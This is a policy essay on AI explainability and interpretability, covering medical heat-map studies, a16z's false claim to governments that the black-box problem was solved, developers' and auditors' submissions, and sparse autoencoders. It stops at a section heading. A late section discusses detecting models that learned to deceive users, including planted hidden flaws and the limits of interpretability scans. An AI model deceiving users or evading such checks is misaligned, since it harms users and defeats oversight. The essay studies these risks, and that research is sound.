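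The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to medical device law that would stop this duty from applying directly to devices. MedTech Europe, the device makers' trade association, had long complained that the Act duplicated existing device law. The complaint is fair for much of the Act, since manufacturers already have to state a device's purpose, performance and remaining risks in its instructions. But device law has no equally explicit duty to make the output interpretable.

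### Do explanations help doctors?

Manufacturers would rather prove that a product works than explain how, because they already test devices in order to sell them, while a duty to explain might rule out their most profitable model. It is therefore convenient for them to argue that validated performance matters more than explanation, though some independent researchers have reached the same conclusion.

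In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that current explainability methods cannot reassure a doctor about an individual decision. They criticised heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the model most. If a model diagnoses pneumonia and the map highlights part of the lung, a doctor who sees a cloudy patch there may assume that the model relied on it. But the same area contains other things, such as the edge of the heart, and the map can't show which of them mattered. The doctor may then be more confident than she should be.

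The three researchers thought explanations were useful for finding faults in a model or auditing it. For decisions about patients, they preferred thorough validation, including tests at hospitals that had not supplied the training data. They compared relying on validation to medicine's use of drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands.

Tests of heat maps support their doubts. In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2021), Arun and colleagues tested eight heat-map methods on chest X-rays and scored how well the maps highlighted the disease, with 1 being perfect. On images of collapsed lungs, the maps scored between 0.02 and 0.22, compared with 0.40 for a network trained to outline the disease. On pneumonia, they scored between 0.16 and 0.52, compared with 0.60 for the network.

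A low score on that test does not prove that a map is unfaithful. If a model relies on the wrong part of an image, a faithful map should show that. To avoid this problem, the researchers next scrambled the numbers the network had learned, which undoes its training, and checked whether the maps changed. A map that barely changes can't give a doctor much information about the model. Five of the eight methods failed this test on the collapsed-lung images and two failed on the pneumonia images.

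*Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists who marked the same images. All seven located disease less well than the radiologists. The gap between the best method and the radiologists was largest for abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes, where a doctor might most want help.

A flawed explanation could still improve decisions, so researchers have also tested how explanations affect clinicians' diagnoses. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 US hospital clinicians short case descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI advice, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate. Advice from a reasonably good model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the same advice with heat maps raised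 it by 4.4 points.

The researchers also gave clinicians advice from models they had deliberately biased, including one that favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. This advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Some clinicians also saw heat maps that pointed to irrelevant parts of the image, which should have warned them, but their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The difference of about two points may be due to chance. The plausible range runs from a small harm to a benefit of seven points, which would still be well short of the 11.3 points lost. The participants were also reading cases online rather than treating patients.

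*Care to Explain?* (2024), a newer study, found that the form of an explanation can affect whether physicians accept good AI advice, but neither form it tested did much to help them reject bad advice. Prinster and colleagues asked 220 physicians to read chest X-rays with AI advice. Some saw a box around the suspicious area, and others saw typical images of the suggested disease for comparison. When the advice was correct, physicians were right 93% of the time with the box and 85% with the comparison images. When it was wrong, they were right only 24% of the time with the box and 26% with the comparison images.

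These results support the manufacturers' position on heat maps but undermine the exemption that software vendors value. The exemption in the Cures Act is based on the assumption that professionals who can review the basis of a recommendation will not rely too heavily on it. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians had an explanation but mostly failed to use it to catch the model's mistakes. Other kinds of explanation, such as a transparent points score, might work better than heat maps, and image software cannot get the exemption anyway. Still, a vendor that cites this research to oppose a duty to explain can't easily claim that an explanation is enough to keep its own product safe without FDA review.

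Rudin has criticised heat maps for much the same reason, because they show which part of an image a model uses but not how the model uses it. The experiments above all test post-hoc explanations, not the interpretable models she recommends instead. They therefore support choosing validation over heat maps, but not over interpretability in general.

### Performance that somebody has measured

Preferring performance to explanation makes sense only if someone measures performance properly. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,450 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, and that randomised trials supported fewer than 2% of them. The other devices may still have been tested, since other kinds of study can show that a device detects disease accurately. But an accurate device may fail to improve care if doctors ignore it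 or trust it too much, and a randomised trial is the best way to find out whether care improves.

When Wong and colleagues independently tested Epic's sepsis model at Michigan, they found that it missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis. They could establish this without knowing why the model missed them. Epic's own validation results did not hold up at Michigan, which shows the danger of accepting a vendor's figures.

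Records of a tool's decisions can also reveal problems. In a six-state pilot, Medicare has been using AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance, and it pays the vendors partly from the savings on refusals. Nonalgorithmic describes government records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so the clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The AI may have been too strict, or it may only have passed doubtful cases to people as intended. Either way, officials can make this comparison without looking inside the model, and it gives them a specific question to ask the vendors.

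The labels that the health IT office is abolishing contain much of the information a hospital needs for such checks, including how the developer validated the tool and how well it performed. The case for relying on validation rather than explanation therefore supports keeping most of the label. Vendors can still provide the information voluntarily, and a hospital can demand it in a contract, though a small practice has less bargaining power than a large hospital chain.

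Radiologists, who have more experience with medical AI than most doctors, asked for better labels. RSNA (2026), a radiologists' professional society, told the office that users would benefit from a standard set of clinically useful disclosures, including the patients a tool is not meant for, its known ways of failing and the situations in which it commonly misses disease. A developer can find these out by testing the model, even if nobody knows how to interpret it.

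## What have AI developers and investors told governments about seeing inside large models?

Testing reveals less about a large language model than about a diagnostic tool, because people use language models for so many things that no set of tests covers them all. Governments have therefore also asked whether anyone can see inside these models. In late 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) told the US President, a House of Lords committee and a US Senate forum that the industry had already solved the problem of seeing inside them.

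### The same claim in three places

Four days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, a16z published a letter to him about it. The firm wrote that advocates of AI safety rules often mention the "black box" nature of the models, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", ensuring the integrity of open-source models. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from If Anyone Builds It, reproduces the sentence, which later embarrassed some of the signatories.

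The firm made the same claim to the Lords inquiry into large language models. UK Parliament's *Large language models* gives the deadline for evidence as 5 September 2023, but the committee numbered a16z's submission LLM0114, straight after OpenAI's, which is dated 5 December. It therefore probably arrived around the start of December, three months late.

Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, repeated the claim to the Senate on 6 December, saying that recent advances "have now solved this problem" (Casado, 2023, *Written Statement of Martin Casado*). He did not name any of these advances, and the firm had not named any to the President or the Lords.

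The texts look like versions of one template. *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models* shares long passages about China with Casado's statement. In the version for the Lords, someone changed most of the references from America to the UK but left in a line about how crucial "America's AI leadership" is. The black-box claim may have reached all three audiences because nobody reread it before reusing the text.

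### Why an investor in start-ups would want it to be true

Casado, arguing against restrictions on open-source AI, told senators that open code is safer because huge numbers of people can search every line for flaws. This works up to a point for ordinary software, because programmers can read it. But a language model's behaviour comes mostly from its parameters, which are billions of numbers, and a million people could look through them without noticing that the model will give dangerous advice in certain situations. Casado's argument applies to AI models only if somebody can interpret those numbers, and the claim that the industry had solved the black-box problem implied that somebody could.

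Venture capital firms make money when the start-ups they back grow, and start-ups can build on open models without paying to train their own. Casado warned that licensing rules would let "incumbent behemoths" push start-ups aside. Ben Horowitz, one of the firm's founders, made the same complaint about Biden's order in Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in D.C* (2024), calling parts of it, including its approach to open source, "stunningly obviously regulatory capture".

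Concern about large incumbents is reasonable whether or not anyone can interpret a neural network. Open models also let outside researchers study how the models work, while closed ones mostly don't. Casado came close to making this argument when he told senators that academics would be shut out of the field without open models.

Yann LeCun, John Carmack, Tyler Cowen and about a dozen others signed the letter to Biden. LeCun ran AI research at Meta, which also had a stake in the outcome because it was releasing its own large models openly. Carmack, a well-known programmer, had an AI start-up, and Cowen is an economist.

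### Who took it back

Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, responded that nearly any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". In 2024 Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, said it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". Both men worked for companies that keep their best models closed and compete with open ones, but a16z could have answered them by naming the advance it was referring to.

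By early June 2024, two of the people involved, Carmack and Casado, had admitted that the claim was untrue. Casado did so when pressed. Carmack said that he "hadn't proofread" the letter and that the sentence was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue".

Neither admission amounts to telling the governments concerned. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to stop the development of superhuman AI, write on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, that as far as they know, neither a16z nor any signatory has contacted the US or UK government to correct the record. They oppose a16z and are selling a book, so their claim isn't conclusive, but the firm could refute it by producing a letter to either government.

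Some of their own figures are less well supported than their account of the letter. They guess that interpretability is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth as far along as it needs to be, and say that researchers understand modern AI less than a thousandth as well as IBM's engineers understood Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. They admit they did not calculate the second figure but stand by it. A regulator should give these figures no more weight than the letter's claim that the problem had been "resolved".

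Casado and Bourgon both talked about risk at the Senate forum. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) argued that we should expect humanity to lose control of the future to very capable AI. MIRI is the non-profit where Yudkowsky and Soares work. Senators without their own technical staff would have had trouble deciding between his view and Casado's.

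The Lords had more help, with evidence from 41 expert witnesses and a computer science professor, Michael Wooldridge, as their adviser. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) quotes a16z's warning against a "government-protected cartel" of large AI companies, and recommends making competition an explicit aim of policy. But it also describes the way a model reaches an answer as a black box, and lists the difficulty of interpreting models among the reasons for uncertainty about using them in high-stakes work. For that list of weaknesses, the committee cited learned societies and universities, but also Microsoft and Google, two of a16z's large commercial opponents. So the committee accepted a16z's point about competition but, with support from these opponents, ignored its point about science.

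### What other developers told the Lords

OpenAI's *Written evidence (LLM0113)* does not mention interpretability. The company told the committee that it tested its models rigorously before release and hired outside experts to attack them. It described the scientific measurement of risks from the most advanced models as "nascent" and asked for more investment in it. These statements were not false, but OpenAI did not tell peers in the submission that it could not explain its own models' answers.

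OpenAI's emphasis on testing suited the company. It already ran behavioural tests, and it suggested using better ones to decide which systems should face heavier duties. A company can pass such tests without understanding its model, but OpenAI might have been unable to meet a duty to explain its models. The advice was also sensible, because tests were, and still are, the most practical way to find out what a model can do.

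Google DeepMind was more forthcoming when its vice-president of research, Zoubin Ghahramani, gave evidence in person to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records that he thought making language models more interpretable was "certainly possible" but challenging. He said people are not very interpretable either, and that he could not always explain his own decisions. He also told the committee that somebody who knew all of a model's hundreds of billions of parameters still would not know how it would affect users. He gave this evidence on 21 November 2023, about two weeks before Casado told senators the opposite.

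Ghahramani used this to argue that transparency about models "is not a panacea" and that governments should regulate AI by sector, according to its use. The conclusion only partly follows. Parameters alone reveal little, as he said, but a transparency rule could require other things, such as test results or the sources of training data. Regulation by sector would also shift some duties from Google, as the maker of a general-purpose model, to whoever deploys the model in a hospital or a bank.

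The other witness that day was Jonas Andrulis, the chief executive of Aleph Alpha, a German developer that wanted customers in healthcare and security. He told the peers that his company could show users "why the machine thinks this is a good answer", along with any information that might contradict the answer. Later, when the committee asked about copyright, he said it was technically impossible to trace a word or sentence back to even a few sources in the training data.

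The two statements are compatible. It is much easier to identify which parts of a document given to a model influenced its answer than which of the billions of documents it was trained on did. Still, Andrulis stressed what he could explain when describing his product, and what nobody could explain when discussing whether authors could make claims against firms like his. He also complained that the EU's planned AI Act did not address the secrecy of rivals that offer their models only through an online interface. Aleph Alpha publishes its methods, so a transparency rule of that kind would have had little effect on it.

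### Anthropic's admission of ignorance

In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took the opposite view from a16z in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that when a model summarises a financial document, its makers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level" why it chooses the words it does. He called this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology.

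Amodei was admitting a defect in his own company's product, which is usually more credible than denying one. But the admission also had commercial uses, and he was open about some of them. He wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability "to create a unique advantage", especially in industries that pay for explanations, and he urged competitors to invest more if they wanted to prevent this. He set the company a goal of being able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He was less confident about a full equivalent of an MRI scan for AI, which he expected within five to ten years.

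One of his examples was mortgages, where he said the inability to see inside a model was "literally a legal blocker" because decisions have to be explainable. This overstates US law. Regulation B requires lenders to give only the principal reasons for a refusal, which Upstart said it could already do for its complex model. The obstacle is real for a chatbot if nobody can establish the reasons for its decisions, and a company that could establish them would have a large market to itself.

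Amodei asked governments for three things. The first was not to make companies scan their models yet, because he thought the practice was so undeveloped that nobody knew what a law should require. This is a good argument against a detailed mandate, since certificates based on unreliable scans would mean little. But the same ignorance could also justify a much stricter rule, that a company may not release a very powerful model until somebody can scan it properly. Amodei nearly stated the premise for this rule when he called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to know nothing about how such systems work. He did not propose the rule, which would have stopped Anthropic from selling its most valuable products.

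He did want companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He expected this to show "who is behaving more responsibly". Anthropic had a large interpretability team and would probably have compared well with other companies. The disclosures would also be useful to a regulator, and Anthropic would have to make them like any other company.

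Finally, he asked for tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China. He argued that a lead of one or two years would give democracies time to get interpretability working before they built the most powerful systems. They probably would not use the lead that way, because American companies would still be racing one another. The controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors whether or not interpretability research advanced.

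About seven weeks earlier, Anthropic had sent the White House its views on what became the AI Action Plan. Anthropic (2025) introduced itself as "working to build reliable, interpretable, and steerable" systems. This describes an aim, but an official reading quickly could take it for a description of the product. Its national security recommendations covered government testing of models, export controls and security at AI laboratories, but not interpretability research. At least in what it told the government that spring, Anthropic therefore recommended chip controls before it argued that they would allow more time for interpretability.

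### Safety research as a way to influence the law

Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies use protective technologies to shape the law that applies to them. Some, such as synthetic data, can help a company keep its activities outside existing rules. Others, including model evaluations and alignment techniques, can draw regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. Amodei's essay fits the second pattern fairly well, because he offers a promising technique, asks the state not to require it, and suggests that companies compete to use it best.

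But the pattern would look the same if the technique worked and the advice was sound. Yew and Judge identify a motive that regulators should examine, but regulators still have to examine the technique. Anthropic's filing also fits their argument less neatly than the essay does. In the filing, Anthropic told the White House that the law should require developers like itself to test for critical national security risks if there was evidence of them. A company that wanted only voluntary standards would have had no reason to write this.

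Commercial incentives also affect which safety research gets done. Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams sorted 80 papers on safe AI development, published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, for *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024). They found few or no papers on three approaches that they did not expect companies to gain much more incentive to pursue: multi-agent safety (what goes wrong when AI systems interact), building deliberately flawed models to study the flaws, and designing systems to be safe from the start.

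Interpretability was not among the neglected approaches. It can help a company debug its models, attract researchers and, if Amodei is right, win customers. Large developers are therefore likely to pay for some of it without public money. That weakens the case for subsidising them, but not the case for funding outside researchers, who have no product to protect and usually lack access to the best models.

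### Selling interpretability to the White House

Outside researchers and a company put that case to the White House in March 2025 in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025), a response to the same request that Anthropic answered. Tom McGrath is the chief scientist of Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools and, according to Contrary Research, began in 2024. David Bau and Dylan Hadfield-Menell are university professors. Sarah Schwettmann co-founded Transluce, a non-profit that audits AI systems under contracts with developers and governments.

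The government had asked how America could stay ahead in AI, and Just Security reports that OpenAI, Google and many others sent in proposals. Bau and colleagues presented interpretability as a way to stay ahead. They called current AI systems "black boxes" and predicted that whoever learned to understand them would dominate the industry, as Google and others came to dominate the internet after AOL faded. They also warned that researchers were studying the reasoning of a Chinese model, DeepSeek R1, because OpenAI didn't give outsiders access to its own models' internal calculations.

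They wanted funding and dedicated computing power for research, and a working group on standards at NIST. They also promoted the National Deep Inference Fabric, a system Bau directs that lets researchers send code to the machines where a company's model runs. The code can read and alter the model's intermediate calculations, but the company keeps the parameters and can limit how much data leaves. This would address the fear of theft, one of the main objections to outside access.

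All four had something to gain. Bau requested funding for a named project that he runs, and the academics' interest was as direct as Goodfire's. Goodfire would find more customers if it could work on closed models, and a government standard for access would help it do that. Unlike the commenters in the FDA consultation, all four disclosed these affiliations on the first pages of their filing.

Their boldest claim was that, because people can inspect every calculation inside an AI system, "no cognitive mystery is beyond reach" with the right tools. As evidence, they cited researchers who had extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any human, and taught them to leading grandmasters. Others had found tens of thousands of features inside Evo 2, a model of biology. These cases show that people can learn something from a superhuman system, but not that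 they can learn everything, and the claim confuses access to the calculations with understanding them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to explaining a car's differential, the device that lets two wheels turn at different speeds. A full description of its atoms would leave nothing out, but someone who wanted to know how it worked would need to hear about the gears.

The July 2025 Action Plan accepted the account that people understand little about these models, stating that the inner workings of the most advanced systems "are poorly understood" (quoted in Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint*, 2025). The plan called for a programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the defence research agency DARPA with the National Science Foundation and the government's AI testing centre. DARPA's *AI Forge Report* (2026) describes the resulting programme, which is meant to complement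 commercial work and make it easier for leading AI companies to invest in the same research.

Bau and colleagues had asked for funding from several of these agencies, so they got part of what they wanted. Other commenters had proposed much the same, so it is hard to credit Bau and colleagues with the result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* also calls advanced systems black boxes and argues for more research, and the federation is a non-profit with no model to sell. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic says that many of the plan's recommendations reflect its own filing, though it still wanted transparency standards.

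By then the government had said in print that a16z's claim was wrong. The firm kept its policy position but gave a different argument for it. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, a16z asks policymakers to protect open-source tools from "undue restraints" because China now leads in open models.

### What researchers can see now

Each artificial neuron in a network produces a number, called its activation, as the network processes an input. In early image models, some neurons had an obvious function, such as detecting wheels. Amodei recounts that when Anthropic's researchers turned to language models in 2021, they found that most neurons responded to an incoherent mixture of words and ideas. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons.

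A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the mixing. It takes a list of activations x, turns it into a much longer list f in which almost every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild the original:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make the following quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

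The first part measures how much the copy x̂ differs from the original. The second penalises the autoencoder for using many entries at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Researchers call the entries features and label them by looking at which texts activate them, often with the help of another AI model.

Anthropic found more than 30 million features this way in one of its commercial models, Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for hesitation. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. Researchers can also turn a feature up or down. When Anthropic turned up the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations. Researchers can follow some of a model's steps by linking features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a feature for Texas and then one for Austin.

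An autoencoder never copies a model's activations perfectly, and the errors make the model's predictions worse. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI describe training an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they ran GPT-4 on the copied activations instead of the real ones, its predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, because the features left out much of the information GPT-4 uses.

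A probe is simpler. Researchers collect activations from texts that they have already labelled, for example as harmful or harmless requests, and fit a formula that predicts the label:

probability = σ(w·x + b)

This uses the same S-shaped function as the credit scorecard. A probe takes little compute to run while a model is in use, but it can only detect things its makers thought of and could find examples of.

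In March 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind compared probes built from sparse autoencoder features with ordinary probes at spotting harmful requests. The autoencoder probes did worse on kinds of request that were absent from the training data. The team published this as a negative result and moved most of its effort away from sparse autoencoders. It still considered them useful for exploring a model when researchers don't know what they are looking for.

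Others have had success with individual neurons. In late 2024 Transluce studied why a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. The researchers had used another AI to write a short description of what activated each neuron. When the model made the mistake, some of the most active neurons were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In dates and verse numbers, 9.11 does come after 9.9. Suppressing these neurons made the model answer correctly. Yudkowsky applauded this but pointed out that the same fault in a five-line program would have been trivial to fix.

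Two studies from late 2026 suggest that neurons may be easier to interpret than researchers had believed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have a single main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time. If this holds in the largest models, researchers could do more of their work without training an autoencoder, which captures only part of the model.

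Even if Cammarata's estimate is correct, the networks would still not be transparent. A neuron with one main function can have others, and about a tenth of the neurons in the estimate have no single main function. Knowing what each part responds to also does not explain what millions of them do together. Goodfire's business would benefit if networks turned out to be readable, and Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, so the two companies are not fully independent of each other. However, anyone can download the model Cammarata studied and check the estimate.

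### Can anyone certify that a danger is absent?

Researchers can show that a model contains a dangerous mechanism by finding it once, and they can test the finding by switching the mechanism off and seeing whether the behaviour stops. But they could rule out such a mechanism only with a complete account of the network or a method they knew would catch every case. As of December 2026, they have neither for any large language model.

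A scan that finds no deception in a model can still lower a regulator's estimate of the risk, but how much depends on the share of deceptive models the scan catches. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has learned to deceive its users. If a scan that catches 95% of such models and raises no false alarms finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.6%. If the scan catches only half of them, the chance falls to about 5%. Nobody can measure the catch rate directly, because nobody has a collection of models that learned to deceive people naturally and were found out.

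Researchers plant faults in models to see whether others can find them. In an Anthropic exercise that Amodei describes, one team gave a model a hidden flaw and several other teams identified it, some using interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but the teams knew that something was wrong with the model. An inspector examining an ordinary model doesn't know whether it has a flaw, and has to decide when to stop looking. A planted flaw may also be easier to find than one that develops during training.

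Nanda, who had sharply criticised a16z, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that no current line of research, including his own field of interpretability, is likely to provide highly reliable safeguards against deception by superhuman systems. He recommended using interpretability as one layer of defence among several. It would be hard to certify a model on that basis. Even if Anthropic met its 2027 goal of reliably detecting "most" problems, some would go undetected, and those could include the most dangerous.

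The claim that the industry had "resolved" the black-box problem was false in 2023 and is still false. Amodei's statement that developers cannot say precisely why a model chooses its words remains broadly correct, though researchers can now partly explain some individual answers. Bau and colleagues may be right that people can eventually understand any AI system, but nobody has shown this yet.

Most of the evidence for these judgements comes from companies with an interest in the answer. Gao worked at OpenAI, Nanda works at Google DeepMind, and the neuron findings come from Goodfire and Anthropic. Some of the evidence may have been unwelcome to these companies, and DeepMind's negative result is more credible for that reason. Outsiders can repeat work on open models, as Transluce's researchers did with Llama, but they need access from the owner to do the same with GPT-4 or Claude.

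## What do firms that sell AI audits and monitoring tools tell governments?

Audit firms gain when regulators want AI models checked, whereas the companies that sell the models gain when regulators trust them. When a city orders employers to have their hiring software audited, those employers become customers for auditors, whether or not the software is any good. Firms that sell AI assurance therefore have little reason to play down the risks of AI, so their evidence can help regulators challenge what model sellers claim. But they have a reason to exaggerate how much an audit can establish, because no regulator would make companies pay for a check that nobody knows how to do.

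### An auditor before the Lords

Holistic AI audits AI systems for companies and publishes a software library with explainability metrics based on SHAP, which it describes in *Enhancing Transparency in AI*. Its co-chief executive, Adriano Koshiyama, gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 8 November 2023, and said "as a disclaimer" that he was a big believer in auditing. He had started as an academic at University College London, auditing AI in industry for a UK government body. He told the peers that some companies were frightened of being audited, so his team told them it had come to provide "assurance" instead.

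He said the auditor first estimates the inherent risk, meaning the risk of using the system with no safeguards, and then tests the system. If the risk is still too high, the auditor helps the client add controls until the business can accept the remaining risk. Koshiyama's team used the same steps for housing associations, police services and recruitment. The same people judged the system and helped to repair it, which rules for financial auditors restrict.

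He sorted the tests into four groups: performance, bias, privacy and security, and transparency. For the first three, he gave examples of tests an auditor can run, such as trying to provoke a chatbot into abuse or get it to leak personal data. For transparency, he mentioned only documentation, such as model cards, the fact sheets that developers publish with their models. None of his examples tested whether an explanation matched what the model did, so a developer could pass an audit like this with complete paperwork even if nobody understood the model.

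Koshiyama acknowledged some limits to auditing. An auditor can check a chatbot's summary against the original document, but needs a database of real court cases to catch an invented one. He did not directly ask for a British audit law, but he spoke well of New York City's law on hiring software and asked the peers, "Can you imagine how many companies and technologies got affected by that?"

Another witness that day, John McDermid, was a professor of safety-critical systems at the University of York and also chaired the company Rapita Systems. He called testing before release necessary but "far from sufficient", because a language model can behave in too many ways. When the UK's air traffic control system failed in 2014, its designers found the fault in 45 minutes because they had built the system to be analysable. If they had just switched it back on, it would have failed again. McDermid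 called this kind of diagnosis a huge research issue for language models. An audit of a model's answers may reveal a problem, but the people who have to fix it also need to know its cause.

### A report card for every system

Three weeks later, Navrina Singh, the founder of Credo AI, addressed a US Senate forum on transparency and explainability. Credo AI sells software that helps companies manage AI risks and comply with rules and standards, including NIST's risk management framework. Credo AI (2021) had sent NIST comments while the agency was planning that framework, and later sold help in meeting it. Firms with practical experience ought to comment on standards, but the people reading the comments at NIST needed to know that Credo AI might profit from the result.

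Singh (2023), in *Written Statement of Navrina Singh*, asked Congress to require companies to report what share of their investment goes to AI safety and governance, and how they evaluate and control their systems. She said every AI system could come with a report card. An assessment before release would cover performance, robustness and fairness, and include "explainability documentation". She named AI Trust Reports, a product of her company, Credo AI, as one way to provide this transparency, and told senators that the reports help start-ups "enhance their marketability". Start-ups that buy a report partly to attract customers have a reason to want their worst results left out.

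Her claim is plausible for performance, which anyone with access to a model can measure, but explainability is harder. Singh wanted disclosures at every level of the industry, starting with foundation models such as GPT-4, but she did not say what explainability documentation for GPT-4 would contain. It might honestly list the methods researchers had tried and how badly each one did, or it might merely present a chart of scores that looks like an explanation. A law that required the document without setting a standard of fidelity would create a market for both kinds.

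Singh also wanted assessors to choose from a wide range of performance metrics and to consult the organisation that built the system about which ones were acceptable. Different uses need different tests, but the credit research showed that two reasonable tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. A developer with a say in the choice could therefore steer the assessment towards a test its system will pass.

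She also asked for leniency, proposing that companies try out their disclosures in "sandboxes", controlled settings with a grace period before any penalties. This is reasonable because explanation methods are immature. It would also suit a firm whose customers are the regulated companies, because those companies would have to buy help with reporting but would face less risk of penalties for what they reported.

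### Who else wanted audits?

The main US consultation on the subject came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Department of Commerce. In its notice, NTIA (2023) asked about measures that would give outsiders reliable evidence that AI systems are legal, effective and safe, and promised a report focusing on the "AI assurance ecosystem". NTIA asked 34 questions, according to its subsequent report, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), and received roughly 1,447 replies, according to the Benton Institute's *NTIA Receives More Than 1,400 Comments on AI Accountability Policy* (2023). Because the agency had already made assurance its subject, firms that sell it did not have to argue that it was worth having.

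The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2023), which represents the auditors of US public companies, welcomed the consultation. Those auditors could add AI audits to the services they already sell. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), whose members would mostly pay for audits, reported "strong apprehensions" about any mandatory third-party audit. It argued that the field still needed more research, standardisation and practitioners. The shortage of practitioners was real, but few people will train as AI auditors until someone requires audits.

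Groups that do not sell audits also backed the auditors' central request. Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests consumer products, wanted developers of high-risk AI to undergo rigorous independent testing, with benchmarks that included explainability. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, another non-profit, asked for mandatory impact assessments, audits and certifications in its *NTIA Request for Comment* (2023). Their support shows that commercial interest was not the only reason for the request, though it does not show that audits work.

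Some of these groups also argued that audits are not enough, which an audit firm is unlikely to volunteer. The Center for American Progress (2023), a think tank, told the agency that audits and certifications "alone are insufficient". It quoted the AI Now Institute, a research group, which thinks audits should not be the main response to harmful AI because they do nothing about the power of large technology companies. Consumer Reports wanted bans on technologies too risky to use, and auditors would earn no fees from banned products.

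Requiring audits would also achieve little without common standards and outside access to closed models. Bau and colleagues asked the White House for both in 2025.

### What auditors have to work with

Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, had collected 390 AI audit tools by September 2023. They counted any software, service, framework or other resource for conducting an audit as a tool. They also interviewed 35 people from 24 organisations who audit AI or build audit tools.

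Most of the tools help people decide what to check or help them measure how a system performs. The researchers counted 184 tools for setting and managing standards, including 75 statements of principle and similar documents. Only 8% of the 184 included any code or data. Another 116 tools measured performance, including 33 for explainability. Just 12 gave auditors controlled access to a model or its data, and only two helped them communicate their results.

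About 42% of the explainability tools (only 14 products) were proprietary, compared with 22% of all the tools. The real share may be higher, because the researchers could count only publicly listed tools. A regulator who relies on a proprietary explainability tool is trusting one closed product to explain another. Among the open performance tools, SHAP was the most popular on the code-sharing site GitHub. One person at a start-up told the researchers, "I'm still not convinced of the validity, even, of some of those methods".

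The auditors worried more about access. For-profit companies had built nine of the 12 access tools. Companies that let researchers query their systems often make them explain their purpose first, which gives the company time to prepare. An auditor from a civil society group complained that the people who get access are usually those "willing to say nice things" about the technology. One journalist preferred to study a system's effects on people without such access, because access on a company's terms can be a trap. This approach works well for finding discrimination but less well for checking explanations, because someone who sees only the outputs cannot compare an explanation with the model's calculations.

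The sample was mostly English-speaking and Western, and the researchers found many interviewees through their own contacts. Some of the researchers audit AI themselves, so they also have an interest in their conclusion that the field needs more resources. But they published their data, so anyone can check their count of the tools. They want policymakers to favour open-source tools, or at least to make vendors publish their methods, which firms that sell proprietary methods would not welcome.

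### Faulty measures in official guidance

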